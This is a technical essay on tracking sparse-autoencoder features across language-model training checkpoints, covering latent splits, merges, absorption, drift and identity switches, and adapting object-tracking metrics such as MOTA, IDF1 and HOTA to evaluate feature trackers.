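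### A latent that fires on 1,000 tokens

Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 of 20,000 tokens, always at the same strength, and the next dictionary replaces it with children that divide those tokens among themselves. If the parent fires on a share $p$ of all tokens and a child on a share $q$, their correlation is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{q}{p}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-q}} .$$

The second factor is close to 1 for latents that fire rarely, so the correlation is roughly the square root of the child's share of the parent's tokens. The table shows what a tracker records with one-to-one matching and a gate of 0.5. In the last two rows, word-specific latents already present at the earlier checkpoint absorb some of the parent's tokens.

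| What happens to the 1,000 tokens | Correlation with the parent | Recorded history |
|---|---|---|
| Two children with 600 and 400 | 0.77 and 0.62 | The parent continues as the larger child; one birth |
| Four children with 250 each | 0.49 each | The parent dies; four births |
| The parent keeps 400, other latents absorb 600 | 0.62 | The parent continues |
| The parent keeps 200, other latents absorb 800 | 0.44 | The parent dies; no births |

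A child passes this gate only if it has at least 260 of the 1,000 tokens, so a split into four or more equal parts always counts as a death. With a gate of 0.7, even a split into halves counts as a death, because each half has a correlation of 0.698 with the parent. If the researcher doesn't subtract the means, each child in an equal four-way split scores exactly 0.5, and the parent continues as one of them.

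When activations vary in strength, a child's similarity to its parent depends on its share of the parent's energy rather than its share of the tokens. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the similarity is the square root of this energy share when the means are not subtracted. Suppose the child with 400 tokens fires twice as strongly as the one with 600. The child with fewer tokens then has 73% of the energy, and the correlations are 0.85 and 0.50. The track now continues through that child, and the other one barely passes the gate.

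The same example in reverse describes merges. If latents with 600 and 400 tokens are replaced by one with 1,000, the 600-token latent continues and the 400-token latent dies. If four latents with 250 tokens each are replaced by one, the record shows four deaths and a birth. A dictionary that happened to use one latent at the first checkpoint, four at the second and one again at the third would produce a total of ten births and deaths without any change in the model. The same-checkpoint control would include such events in its noise floor, but it wouldn't show which deaths were really splits.

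Stecher and colleagues' method works this way. They record when a matched latent moves up or down their hierarchy of broad and narrow firing patterns, but they have no event for a split or a merge. A 600/400 split would therefore appear as the narrowing of a continuing latent and the birth of an unrelated one.

Splitting could also affect one of their main conclusions, that persistent latents recruit later ones. Their evidence is that in Pythia-160M, the share of active latents under a persistent latent in the hierarchy rises from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. But the hierarchy links latents in different layers, so a feature with one broad latent in layer 2 and several narrow ones in layer 8 would produce the same pattern even if nothing new had formed.

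They checked for absorption. In 99.6% of the 916 links among the persistent latents' descendants, the two latents shared fewer than half of their top eight tokens. From this they concluded that the links reflect related contexts rather than a general concept and its special cases. But this test can't detect absorption, because an absorbed general latent doesn't fire where the specific one does, so the two wouldn't overlap enough to be linked.

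### Allowing several partners

The simplest remedy is many-to-one matching, which matches each new latent to its nearest old one. In the 600/400 case, both children match the parent, and the tracker can record a split. This doesn't help with four children of 250 tokens each, because they still fail the gate.

The Containment Index would accept them, because it equals 1 when measured as a share of each child's tokens, but it also produces many false parents. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-2 latent that fires on about 20% of tokens and has no apparent meaning. Containment makes it a perfect parent for most of the readable latents. Another latent responds to words for times, such as "today" and "morning", but also fires weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so containment makes a latent for political parties its child.

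To exclude such pairs, they add a condition on directions. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, take its direction $d^*$, and compute

$$\min\big(d^*\!\cdot d_{\text{child}},\ d^*\!\cdot d_{\text{parent}}\big).$$

The score is high only if both latents help reconstruct the child's concept. It was high for two real children of the time latent and low for the political one. To use it across checkpoints, a researcher would first have to align the two sets of activations.

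A more direct test compares the parent with all its children together. For a candidate set of new latents $S$, find the weighted sum that best fits the old latent's activations:

$$\min_{\beta\ge0}\ \sum_t\Big(z_{\text{old}}(t)-\sum_{j\in S}\beta_j\,z_j(t)\Big)^2 .$$

In the example, the children's activations add up to the parent's, so their sum has a correlation of 1 with the parent whether there are two children or four. If one of the four is missing from the new dictionary, the sum of the other three still has a correlation of 0.86. With thousands of latents to choose from, some combination will fit almost anything, so the researcher should consider only small sets of latents that fire mostly on tokens where the parent fires, and check the fit on new text.

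Chanin and colleagues use a similar test to count splits within one dictionary. They train a classifier for a known concept, such as "starts with L", on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They count a split when adding a latent raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. A tracker could use the old latent's firing as the concept to predict, but this is unlikely to explain every unmatched latent. In Li's vision models, even a weighted sum of all the latents in the other dictionary rarely reproduced the effect of a poorly matched one, so many mismatches between seeds aren't clean splits.

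Leask and colleagues match groups of latents by linking any two latents from different dictionaries whose decoder cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, then treating each connected group as a unit. A parent and its two children form one group, and so do all fifteen latents in the colour and shape example. Swapping whole groups between dictionaries improved reconstruction on average, which suggests that the swapped latents serve similar functions. The right threshold varies, and they chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after looking at the data. If the threshold is too low, a few broad latents could join many unrelated ones into a single huge group.

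Optimal transport gives the share of a latent's mass that goes to each later latent. In Suvorikova and colleagues' idealised model of a split, a child with 60% of the parent's energy receives 60% of the parent's mass, without a gate. In their model of absorption, the general latent sends the absorbed share of its mass to the specific latent and the rest to its own successor.

The shares can also differ by direction. In two dictionaries for a small story-writing model, one latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 99% of its mass to a similar latent in the other dictionary, but that was only 55% of the second latent's mass. The first latent therefore looks like part of the second. These readings are exact only when the related latents are considered alone, because other latents in a full dictionary compete for the same mass.

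When single latents can't be matched even in groups, a researcher can still compare the subspaces they span, which are more reproducible across seeds.

### Methods for dividing cells and changing groups

Biologists who follow cells under a microscope can't use radar's rule that each object has at most one successor, because cells divide. Cell trackers therefore often include division as an event of its own and let it compete with ordinary continuation. For latents, the problem would be

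$$\max_{x,y}\ \sum_{i,j}s_{ij}\,x_{ij}+\sum_i\sum_{j<k}\big(s_{i,jk}-\kappa\big)\,y_{i,jk} .$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if old latent $i$ continues as $j$, and $y_{i,jk}$ is 1 if it splits into $j$ and $k$. The score $s_{i,jk}$ is the correlation between the parent and the sum of its two children, and $\kappa$ is a fixed penalty for declaring a split. Each latent, old or new, can take part in only one event.

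In the 600/400 case, continuing through the larger child scores 0.77 and splitting scores $1-\kappa$, so the tracker records a split if $\kappa$ is below 0.23. If the children have 950 and 50 tokens, continuation scores 0.97, and the tracker ignores the smaller child unless $\kappa$ is below 0.03. The penalty $\kappa$ therefore determines how uneven a recorded split can be. At $\kappa=0.1$, the smaller child needs a little under a fifth of the tokens for the tracker to record a split. The Hungarian algorithm can't solve this version of the problem, but a general integer-programming solver can if gating leaves only a few candidates for each latent.

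Cell trackers can also use biological rules to improve their matches. A cell normally divides into two daughters, which start out close together and are about as large in total as their mother. Each daughter needs time before it can divide again. Cells rarely fuse, so a merge in the record usually means the software failed to separate two neighbours. For latents, only the rule about size has a clear counterpart, since the children's tokens should add up to the parent's. Latents can split into any number of parts and merge again at the next checkpoint.

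Absorption breaks the rule that each latent takes part in only one event. The "short" latent continues its own history and also part of the history of "starts with S". As with the two aircraft that share one radar detection, a tracker would have to match two old latents to the same new one without recording that either had ended.

Research on changing networks offers a closer comparison. Communities in a social network gain and lose members, split and merge, and the members keep their identities, as tokens do when a researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint. A common approach is to match communities by the overlap of their members and allow several matches each. For latents, two shares distinguish the main cases:

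| Share of the old latent's tokens on which the new one fires | Share of the new latent's tokens on which the old one fired | Likely event |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Continuation |
| Low | High | The new latent is one part of a split |
| High | Low | The old latent is one part of a merge |
| Low | Low | The latents are unrelated |

For a child with 250 tokens, the two shares are 0.25 and 1, so it counts as part of a split even though its correlation with the parent fails the gate. The table has the same weakness as containment, because any narrow latent looks like part of a latent that fires on a fifth of all text. It is still necessary to check direction or effect.

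### Dictionaries with a hierarchy

Another approach is to train dictionaries that are less likely to split or absorb latents. The Matryoshka autoencoder orders its latents and has to reconstruct each activation several times, from larger and larger initial portions of the list. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains, the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents is

$$\hat x^{(m)}=\sum_{i\le m}z_i\,d_i+b_{\text{pre}},$$

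and training minimises the error for every chosen $m$. If "starts with S" is among the first latents and "short" comes later, the smallest reconstruction can't use the "short" latent, so the general latent has to fire on "short" itself. On artificial data with known parents and children, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that this design recovers both levels, while a standard dictionary mixes them.

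*Tree SAE* assigns each child feature to a parent feature and lets the child fire only when the parent does. On GPT-2, its dictionaries did about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries on splitting and absorption, and both did better than TopK. Its dictionaries also contained substantially more parent-child pairs that passed both the firing and direction tests.

For tracking, the main benefit is that the parent keeps firing when children appear. In the 1,000-token example, the old parent would match the new parent with a correlation near 1 regardless of the number of children, and the children would be births with a known parent.

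Neither design guarantees that two dictionaries will have the same hierarchy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't ensure that the same useful latents recur across runs or sparsity levels. Tree dictionaries have many dead latents, and training moves dead children to parents with a large share of the remaining error. A child could therefore have different parents at two checkpoints because of how the dictionaries were trained, and a tracker that relied on the tree would wrongly record this as a change in the model.

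## Has the feature changed its meaning, or has the tracker switched features?

A track can run unbroken from the first checkpoint to the last even though its latent fires on very different text by the end. For example, the latent might fire on the word "century" early in training and on login code later. Either the same feature now responds to something new (a meaning change), or the track has moved from one feature to another (an identity switch).

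Let $f(c)$ be the feature behind the track's latent at checkpoint $c$. An identity switch happens between checkpoints $c$ and $c'$ if $f(c)\neq f(c')$. A meaning change happens if $f(c)=f(c')$ but the feature responds to different inputs or has a different effect on the output. In both cases, a researcher would see that the latent's top examples have changed, and she can't tell from this alone which one happened because she doesn't observe $f$.

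ID switches are easier to detect in video because people can mark the true targets by hand. *ABCTracker* (2020), a tool for following ants, bees and other animals, defines an ID switch as an incorrect association that makes a track jump from one target to another. The benchmark *MOTChallenge* (2020) also counts a switch whenever a marked target gets a different track from its last one, even if the old track merely broke off and a new one replaced it. For features, a break like that would show up as a false death and a false birth, so ABCTracker's narrower definition is the useful one.

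### One latent number, several histories

SAE-Track starts each dictionary from the previous one's weights, and its "shifting" latents are a good example of the problem. Xu and colleagues describe them as features that "alter their primary semantic association", which is a change of meaning. But in an appendix they list shifting among the reasons initial features can't be followed, and say the features "evolve into other features", which sounds more like a switch.

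The model may have reused one feature for a new purpose. Alternatively, another latent may have started representing "century", which allowed this one to shift to something the dictionary was reconstructing badly.

A milder case is latent 20242 in layer 4 of Pythia-410M, which fires on the word "firm". Xu and colleagues print six examples from each of three periods. At step 0, three are about companies and three use "firm" to mean solid or resolute. Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, four are about companies, and at the end of training all six are. They explain this as the feature first responding to the word alone and then narrowing to the word's most prominent meaning.

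That may be right, but the examples would also fit if the model had formed two new features, one for each sense, and the latent had followed one of them. They would fit even if the latent had never stopped firing on "firm mattress", because top examples show only the strongest activations, and a small change in ranking can remove a whole sense from the list.

### How small steps add up

A tracker that compares only neighbouring checkpoints can also lose a feature without making a bad match. A cosine gate of 0.7 accepts a rotation of up to 45.6 degrees. Two such rotations in the same direction total 91.1 degrees, so after two accepted matches the latent's direction can be perpendicular to the original.

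The post *When is correlation transitive* derives the general limits. If the first vector has similarity $a$ to the second, and the second has similarity $b$ to the third, then

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\ \le\ s_{13}\ \le\ ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} .$$

When $a=b$, the lower limit is $2a^2-1$, which is positive only if $a$ exceeds about 0.707. The conventional gate of 0.7 is therefore slightly too low to guarantee any similarity after two steps. *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance* (Dubrovskiy, 2022) gives a simpler but looser rule. If distance is one minus the absolute correlation, the distance between the ends is at most twice the sum of the distances for the two steps. Under this rule, two steps at 0.7 guarantee nothing, but two at 0.9 guarantee an absolute correlation of at least 0.6 between the ends.

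These are worst cases, in which the second step continues in the direction of the first. If the steps are in unrelated directions, the expected similarity is the product $ab$, so two steps at 0.7 give 0.49 and six give 0.12. For the expected similarity after six steps to be 0.7, each step would need a similarity of about 0.94.

Firing patterns drift in the same way. For example, each of four latents might fire at constant strength on 1,000 of the 20,000 numbered positions in a token sample. The set of positions shifts by 400 from one checkpoint to the next.

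| Checkpoint | Tokens on which the latent fires | Correlation with the previous latent | Tokens shared with the first latent | Correlation with the first latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 401 to 1,400 | 0.58 | 600 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 801 to 1,800 | 0.58 | 200 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1,201 to 2,200 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.05 |

Neighbouring latents share 600 tokens, or 3% of the sample. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 5% of tokens would share 0.25% by chance, so the correlation is $(0.03-0.0025)/(0.05\times0.95)=0.58$. Every match passes a gate of 0.5, so the tracker records one continuous feature, although the first and last latents share no tokens.

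A track like this could be long enough to count as persistent under Stecher and colleagues' rule. Their persistent latents don't seem to have drifted this far, because the latents' firing patterns at step 1,000 already correlate strongly with their final ones. But that evidence comes from comparing the ends of the tracks directly, which is not part of the matching procedure.

### Comparing the ends

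Computer vision has a well-studied version of this problem. A template tracker finds the image region that best matches a stored picture of the object. Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker (2003), in *The Template Update Problem*, tried three ways of maintaining that picture on a 972-frame video of a car. When they kept the first picture throughout, the tracker lost the car after frame 312 because the car's appearance had changed. When they replaced the picture at every frame, small errors accumulated, and by about frame 200 the template had drifted off the car. The third method realigned each new picture with the first one, and skipped the replacement if the two alignments disagreed too much. It followed the car to the end.

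For latents, the equivalent is to use neighbouring checkpoints to find a candidate and then compare it with the first latent in the track. In the example, this would reveal the drift at the third checkpoint, where the correlation with the first latent is 0.16. A car is still the same car at frame 972, so any departure from it is an error, but a feature may really have changed. A tracker that always pulled its matches back toward the first latent would hide that change.

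It helps to check how similarity falls as the gap between checkpoints grows. Suppose latents at neighbouring checkpoints have a similarity of 0.9 across six steps. If the feature is constant and each dictionary adds its own independent error, the first and last latents should also have a similarity of about 0.9. If the latent wanders in random directions, that similarity should be about 0.53, and if it rotates steadily in one direction, the similarity will be lower still. *When is correlation transitive* makes a related point about three variables. If A and B correlate at 0.5, B and C at 0.5, and A and C at 0.4 instead of the expected 0.25, all three probably share a common factor.

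If the first and last latents in a track have low similarity, either the feature changed or the tracker switched to another one. A researcher can then search the last checkpoint's dictionary for a latent that fires on the same tokens as the first latent. If there is one, the original feature has probably survived outside the track, which suggests that the tracker switched. If several dictionaries for the last checkpoint contain no such latent, the feature either died or changed its meaning. Even if the first and last latents have high similarity, the track could have left the feature in the middle and returned to it later.

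### Matching in both directions

A correct track shouldn't depend on the direction of time. Kalal, Mikolajczyk and Matas (2010), in *Forward-Backward Error*, use this to detect tracking failures. They follow a point forwards through a video, then backwards from where it ended, and reject the track if the point doesn't return to its starting place. On artificially distorted photographs, 65% of the tracked points were correct. Accepting only points that returned to within one pixel of their starting place kept 95% of the correct ones, and 96% of the accepted points were correct.

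The forward-backward test is useless for many feature trackers. Correlation is symmetric, so optimal assignment picks the same pairs whichever checkpoint comes first, and the test always passes. Kalal and colleagues exclude trackers whose forward and backward results agree by construction. The four drifting latents would pass even under nearest-neighbour matching, because each latent and its match in the adjacent checkpoint are closest to each other.

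The test could be informative for warm starts, where the order of training can affect where a latent ends up. Xu and colleagues ran SAE-Track backward but didn't check whether each latent retraced its own path. A researcher could start the backward run from the forward run's last dictionary, so that each latent has the same number in both runs. If the latent for login code goes back to "century", its path is at least repeatable, but that wouldn't prove a meaning change, since a dictionary might make the same switch between features in both directions. If the latent ends on some unrelated word, the dictionary's training history determined at least one of the two paths, and the claim that the feature changed its meaning becomes hard to defend.

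Neuroscientists have used both checks on recordings of brain cells. *CaImAn an open source tool for scalable calcium imaging data analysis* matches neurons across six days of recordings from a mouse. It found 686 distinct cells, 162 of which appeared on all six days. Forward and backward matching agreed very closely. The paper also compares direct matches between two days with those made through the combined record of all six days.

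### Adding checkpoints

Xu and colleagues skipped most of the later checkpoints. If a latent shifts between steps 28,000 and 33,000, for example, it can be checked at four more public checkpoints in between.

The most useful evidence is a checkpoint at which the model has both features. If several dictionaries for step 30,000 contain one latent for "century" and another for login code, the two features are distinct at that step, and a track that leads from one to the other has very probably switched features. The main alternative is that one feature split into these two, but that would require an earlier feature that responded to both.

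Other outcomes are less clear. A gradual shift, with the latent firing on both kinds of text for a while, suggests that the feature changed its meaning. But a warm-started latent that moves from one feature to another may also pass through directions where it picks up both. An abrupt jump suggests that the tracker switched features, but the feature's meaning may also have changed abruptly, since models can learn that way.

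Adding checkpoints also adds links, and each link allows some drift. If five links replace one and the gate stays the same, the total permitted rotation is five times as large. If the steps go in random directions, a gate of 0.7 over the whole gap corresponds to 0.93 for each fifth of it. Independently trained dictionaries often disagree by more than a 0.93 gate allows, even on a single checkpoint, so the tighter gate would break many good tracks. It's probably better to keep a tolerant gate between neighbouring checkpoints and add a separate one between the two ends of the track.

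### Following a fixed set of inputs

A researcher can choose texts in advance, label them, and measure a latent's response to each group at every checkpoint, instead of looking for the texts that activate it most. For "firm" she would need sentences about companies and sentences about mattresses. For authentication she might use prose containing the word "authentication", login code without that word, other code, and prose about passwords.

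Some fine-tuning studies already do part of this with a dictionary they train once and then freeze. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen dictionary as a fixed coordinate system and measures the average change in each latent's activation,

$$D_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{(x,\tau)\in\mathcal S}\big|z_i(x,\tau;\theta)-z_i(x,\tau;\theta_0)\big| ,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta$ the current one, and $\mathcal S$ a set of token positions $\tau$ in texts $x$. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) runs 115 neutral prompts through every fine-tuning checkpoint. As one of its baselines, it encodes the average activation with a frozen dictionary of 256 latents. It then uses the changes to predict emergent misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning.

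Both measures show how much a latent has changed but not what it now responds to. A latent that stops responding to "century" and starts responding to login code can have the same $D_i$ as one that fires less strongly on everything. Averaging over prompts before encoding also makes it impossible to tell which prompt caused a change. To study meaning, the researcher would have to keep the groups separate.

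A frozen dictionary rules out switches caused by retraining, but the model can still change so that a different feature comes to lie in the direction the latent reads. A frozen dictionary also works only while the model's directions stay roughly in place. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the encoder rows of the final dictionary's persistent latents with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.58 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.44 in Pythia-410M, so old encoders evidently work poorly on the finished model. Over long stretches of pretraining, a researcher could instead fit a new linear probe for each labelled group at each checkpoint.

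The choice of measure also matters. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* tracks the line angle to which each neuron responds most. Noisier recordings make estimates of this angle less certain but don't bias them, whereas some other measures shift systematically as noise increases. For latents, the share of the response that goes to each group is probably a safer measure than the total strength of the response, which may fall just because a dictionary is badly trained.

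Suppose the tracked latent stops responding to "firm mattress". If another latent starts responding to it at the same checkpoint, that latent has taken over the response, through either a switch or a split. If no latent responds but a probe still distinguishes the two senses of "firm", the dictionary has failed to capture the distinction. If the probe fails too, the model may have dropped the distinction, and it becomes more plausible that a single feature has narrowed.

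### Checking the causal role

A latent might respond to new text but still do the same job, such as raising the probability of words about access and permission. Li's output test, which removes each of two matched latents and compares how the output changes, seems like a natural way to check this. It rejects bad matches well across seeds. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents or when the second dictionary had random decoder directions.

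But the test compares effects on the same inputs, so two latents that never fire on the same token can't pass, even if they push the output in the same direction. To check a suspected meaning change, the researcher would have to average each latent's effect on the output scores over the tokens where it fires, then compare the averages. She should also do this for shuffled pairs, because many latents may favour the same common words.

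If the averages agree much better than those of shuffled pairs, the role has probably continued, though two different features can have the same role. Disagreement supports a switch, but a feature could also acquire new inputs and a new role together. Li planned to test how closely role and meaning go together by checking whether latents that pass keep their descriptions, but the available image labels described too few latents.

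The best evidence that the tracker switched features would be two features that coexist at some checkpoint, with the track following the first before that checkpoint and the second after it. The best evidence that the feature changed its meaning would be a gradual change in its responses, a steady causal role, and no sign of the old feature anywhere else.

### What makes it the same feature?

Even perfect measurements might not settle every case, because researchers disagree about what makes a feature at one checkpoint the same feature at a later one. The question is simpler for neurons, because a cell's place in the brain doesn't depend on what it responds to. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* follows cells over 47 days by their anatomy, and matches about half of them between any two sessions. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*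 describes earlier work by Driscoll and colleagues, in which the same neurons gradually changed the maze locations they preferred while the mice went on performing almost perfectly. Researchers can still make tracking errors with neurons, but they know that such an error means mistaking one cell for another. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* estimates this error from the overlap of the cells' shapes.

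A single artificial neuron has a similar anchor, but a feature spread over many neurons doesn't.

One answer is to identify a feature by what it responds to, as Stecher and colleagues do when they define a feature's function as its firing pattern. A latent that has moved from "century" to login code is then a new feature, however gradual the move. An advantage is that anyone can check this on a sample of text. But similarity, unlike identity, isn't transitive. If each of the four drifting latents is the same feature as the one before it, then the first and fourth are the same feature despite having no token in common. Requiring every latent to resemble the first would avoid this, but then the answer depends on which checkpoint comes first. Crosscoders are stricter, since they tend to represent a move to new tokens as the death of one latent and the birth of another.

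On another view, a feature is a continuing mechanism that can take on a new role. *Intrinsically Dynamic Network Communities* (2011) makes this argument about social groups, noting that a laboratory or a company can outlast all its members. Xu and colleagues' description of features as shifting suggests something similar. It is hard to say what continues, though. The best candidate is probably the set of weights that write the feature's direction and read it in later layers, but under superposition the same weights serve many features. A constant latent number isn't enough, because it belongs to the dictionary rather than to the model.

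The third view is that identity over time is a convention. The survey *Community Discovery in Dynamic Networks* (2017) calls such decisions "necessarily arbitrary" and illustrates them with the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. In *Challenges in Community Discovery on Temporal Networks*, Cazabet and Rossetti (2019) add a second ship built from the discarded planks. If the original ship is A, the fully repaired one is B, and the one built from the old planks is C, an algorithm that matches each step to the next identifies A with B, while one that matches similar groups at any distance in time identifies A with C. Cazabet and Rossetti observe that every algorithm makes this choice, usually implicitly. *Evaluating Community Detection Algorithms for Progressively Evolving Graphs* (2020) deliberately includes such cases in a benchmark.

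Features can raise the same puzzle. Suppose the "century" latent gradually shifts to responding to login code, and a new latent for "century" appears near the end of training. If we match each checkpoint to the next, we conclude that the original feature now responds to login code, but if we match the first checkpoint directly to the last, we conclude that it still responds to "century".

The conventional view seems the most useful for choosing a tracker, as long as the researcher picks a matching rule that suits her question and states it in advance. If she wants to know when a model began to respond to login code, she needs to match features by response. If she wants to reuse an old probe, she needs to match them by direction. If she wants to know whether training builds new abilities out of old parts, she needs to match them by mechanism. Once she has fixed the rule, an association can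 still be wrong under it, so identity switches remain possible on this view.

It may be impossible to tell whether the tracker has switched features. In the artificial data of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for example, dictionaries recover a subspace but not the individual features in it. In such cases, tracking the subspace is easier to justify than tracking any single direction.

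Cazabet and Rossetti describe event graphs, which record changing groups without giving each one a permanent label. An event graph has a node for each group at each time and an arrow wherever one group continues into another. For latents, a researcher could draw arrows between distant checkpoints as well as neighbouring ones and note the evidence for each arrow. Someone with a different question could then use the same graph with a different rule for which latents count as the same feature.

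## How can tracking errors be measured without ground truth?

Researchers score video trackers against hand-marked paths, which don't exist for the features of a real model. The video scores are still useful because they show which tracking errors are most serious, and researchers can apply them to artificial data whose true features they know.

### Scores for known identities

The oldest of the three common scores is MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), which Bernardin and Stiefelhagen (2008), in *Evaluating Multiple Object Tracking Performance*, define as

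$$\text{MOTA}=1-\frac{\text{FN}+\text{FP}+\text{IDSW}}{\text{GT}} .$$

FN is the number of missed detections, FP the number of false alarms, and GT the number of true detections in all frames. IDSW is the number of times an object gets a different track from the one it had when the tracker last detected it.

Ristani, Solera and colleagues (2016), in *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking*, introduced IDF1, which compares whole tracks. It pairs each true track with at most one computed track, in the way most favourable to the tracker:

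$$\text{IDF1}=\frac{2\,\text{IDTP}}{2\,\text{IDTP}+\text{IDFP}+\text{IDFN}} .$$

IDTP counts the detections on which paired tracks agree. IDFN counts the true detections left over, and IDFP the computed ones.

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, multiply a detection score by an association score and take the square root:

$$\text{HOTA}=\sqrt{\text{DetA}\cdot\text{AssA}},\qquad \text{DetA}=\frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP}+\text{FN}+\text{FP}},$$

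$$\text{AssA}=\frac{1}{\text{TP}}\sum_{c}\frac{\text{TPA}(c)}{\text{TPA}(c)+\text{FNA}(c)+\text{FPA}(c)} .$$

The sum runs over the TP correct detections. For each detection $c$, TPA is the number of detections that share both its object and its track, including $c$. FNA is the number of the object's detections that are missing or in another track, and FPA is the number of the track's detections that belong to another object or to none.

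Suppose an object is present in ten frames and the tracker detects it in all of them, but gives it a new track after the sixth. MOTA counts the switch as one error in ten, for a score of 0.90. IDF1 matches the object to the six-frame track, leaving four true and four computed detections unmatched, so the score is $12/(12+4+4)=0.60$. For HOTA, the first six detections each score 0.6 because their track covers six of the object's ten frames, and the last four each score 0.4. The average is 0.52, and because detection is perfect, HOTA is $\sqrt{0.52}\approx0.72$.

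With checkpoints in place of frames, the same formulas give these scores:

| What the tracker records over ten checkpoints | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, with a new track after the sixth | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One feature, with a new track after the ninth | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| One feature, with a separate track at the fifth only | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| One feature, with nothing recorded after the sixth | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
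| One track for two features, the first present at checkpoints 1 to 6 and the second at 7 to 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

MOTA counts a switch as one error, in the frame where it happens, and treats everything afterwards as correct. Bernardin and Stiefelhagen chose this deliberately because, they argue, counting every frame after a switch as an error would make the score depend drastically on when the switch occurred.

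That dependence is desirable when tracing a feature's history. A break after the sixth checkpoint separates the feature's first appearance from its role in the finished model, while a mismatch at a single checkpoint hardly matters. Yet MOTA penalizes the mismatch more. The problem grows with the number of checkpoints. If a track breaks halfway through Pythia's 154 checkpoints, MOTA is 0.99 and IDF1 is 0.50.

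Ristani and colleagues illustrate this with airport security staff following a suspect. One tracker changes the suspect's label once and has the right label for 67% of his path. A second tracker changes it seven times but has the right label for 83%. The staff would probably prefer the second tracker. In the researchers' own recordings of more than 2,700 people, the number of breaks in a person's track correlated only weakly (−0.24) with the share of that person's detections that were correctly identified.

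The last row of the table is the most worrying for a study of features. One feature vanishes, another forms, and the tracker joins them, which is an identity switch in the narrow sense. MOTA is perfect because neither feature ever changes its label. IDF1 and HOTA penalize the error, and splitting HOTA's association score into recall and precision shows what kind of error it is. Recall is 0.52 and precision is 1 in the first row, while recall is 1 and precision is 0.52 in the last.

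IDF1 also has a flaw. It is higher in the fourth row, where the tracker never finds the feature after the sixth checkpoint, than in the first row, where it finds the feature at every checkpoint. HOTA is correctly lower in the fourth row, so it seems the best of the three for comparing feature trackers.

### Planting features in artificial data

All of these scores require data with known features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial 768-dimensional activations built from 16,384 planted features, 10,880 of which are arranged in hierarchies. It treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and measures precision and recall. But it describes a single fixed model, so no features appear or change. A brief search of papers since mid-2025 found no benchmark for tracking features across checkpoints.

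Such a benchmark wouldn't be hard to build. The artificial activation at checkpoint $c$ could be

$$x^{(c)}(t)=R^{(c)}\sum_j s_j^{(c)}\,a_j^{(c)}(t)\,g_j ,$$

where the researcher writes the schedule. Setting the strength $s_j^{(c)}$ to zero before some checkpoint plants a birth, and setting it to zero afterwards plants a death. The matrix $R^{(c)}$ rotates all the directions. Changing the tokens on which $a_j^{(c)}$ is active plants a meaning change, and dividing one feature's tokens between two new features plants a split. The researcher then trains dictionaries on these activations, runs the tracker, and compares its record with the schedule.

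Including dictionaries of known quality would help. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests scoring methods on dictionaries with random weights, one with shuffled decoder directions, and a perfect one built from the planted features. If a feature tracker makes errors with perfect dictionaries, the errors come from association. If it finds long tracks in random dictionaries, something is wrong with the tracker.

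HOTA uses a threshold to decide whether a detection is close enough to the true object, and Luiten and colleagues average the score over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. With planted features, closeness could be measured by the cosine between a latent and the true direction, and averaging over thresholds would keep the score from depending on one arbitrary cutoff. Splits need separate treatment because HOTA gives each object a single identity throughout. A simple solution is to count how many planted splits the tracker finds and how many splits it reports that were not planted.

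Planted features can reveal every kind of tracking error, but only for the events in the schedule. If the planted features are easier to recover than real ones, the measured error rate will be too low. The artificial data in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* included features confined to one plane, which dictionaries couldn't recover individually. A benchmark without such cases would underestimate every tracker's error rate.

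A toy network that learns its own features would be more realistic. The researcher could keep a concept, such as an invented word, out of the training data until step 5,000. Any track for that concept starting before then must be wrong, at least at its beginning. But she controls only the data, so she wouldn't know exactly when the network formed the feature or whether it later split.

### Controls on real checkpoints

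Other tests work on real models, though each detects only some errors. A researcher can measure chance matches by shuffling the token positions of one checkpoint's activations and matching again. Each latent keeps its firing rate but loses its connection to the text, so every accepted match is false.

This control mostly catches errors among rare latents. Suppose a latent fires on one of 20,000 positions, and the other dictionary has 10,000 latents that also fire once each, at random positions. There is a 39% chance that at least one of them correlates perfectly with it. For latents that fire on 100 positions, the control is too easy to pass, because two of them need to share about 50 positions to pass a correlation gate of 0.5, and by chance they share half a position on average.

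The more likely mistake is to match a latent with one closely related to the correct one. *The respective activation and silencing of striatal direct and indirect pathway neurons*, a study of brain cells in mice, uses two sets of false matches as controls. One shuffles the matched cells, and the other replaces every cell in one session with its closest neighbour. For latents, the second control would replace each match with the second-best candidate. If the original matches do no better than these replacements on some independent test, the tracker is finding groups of related latents but can't distinguish the latents within each group.

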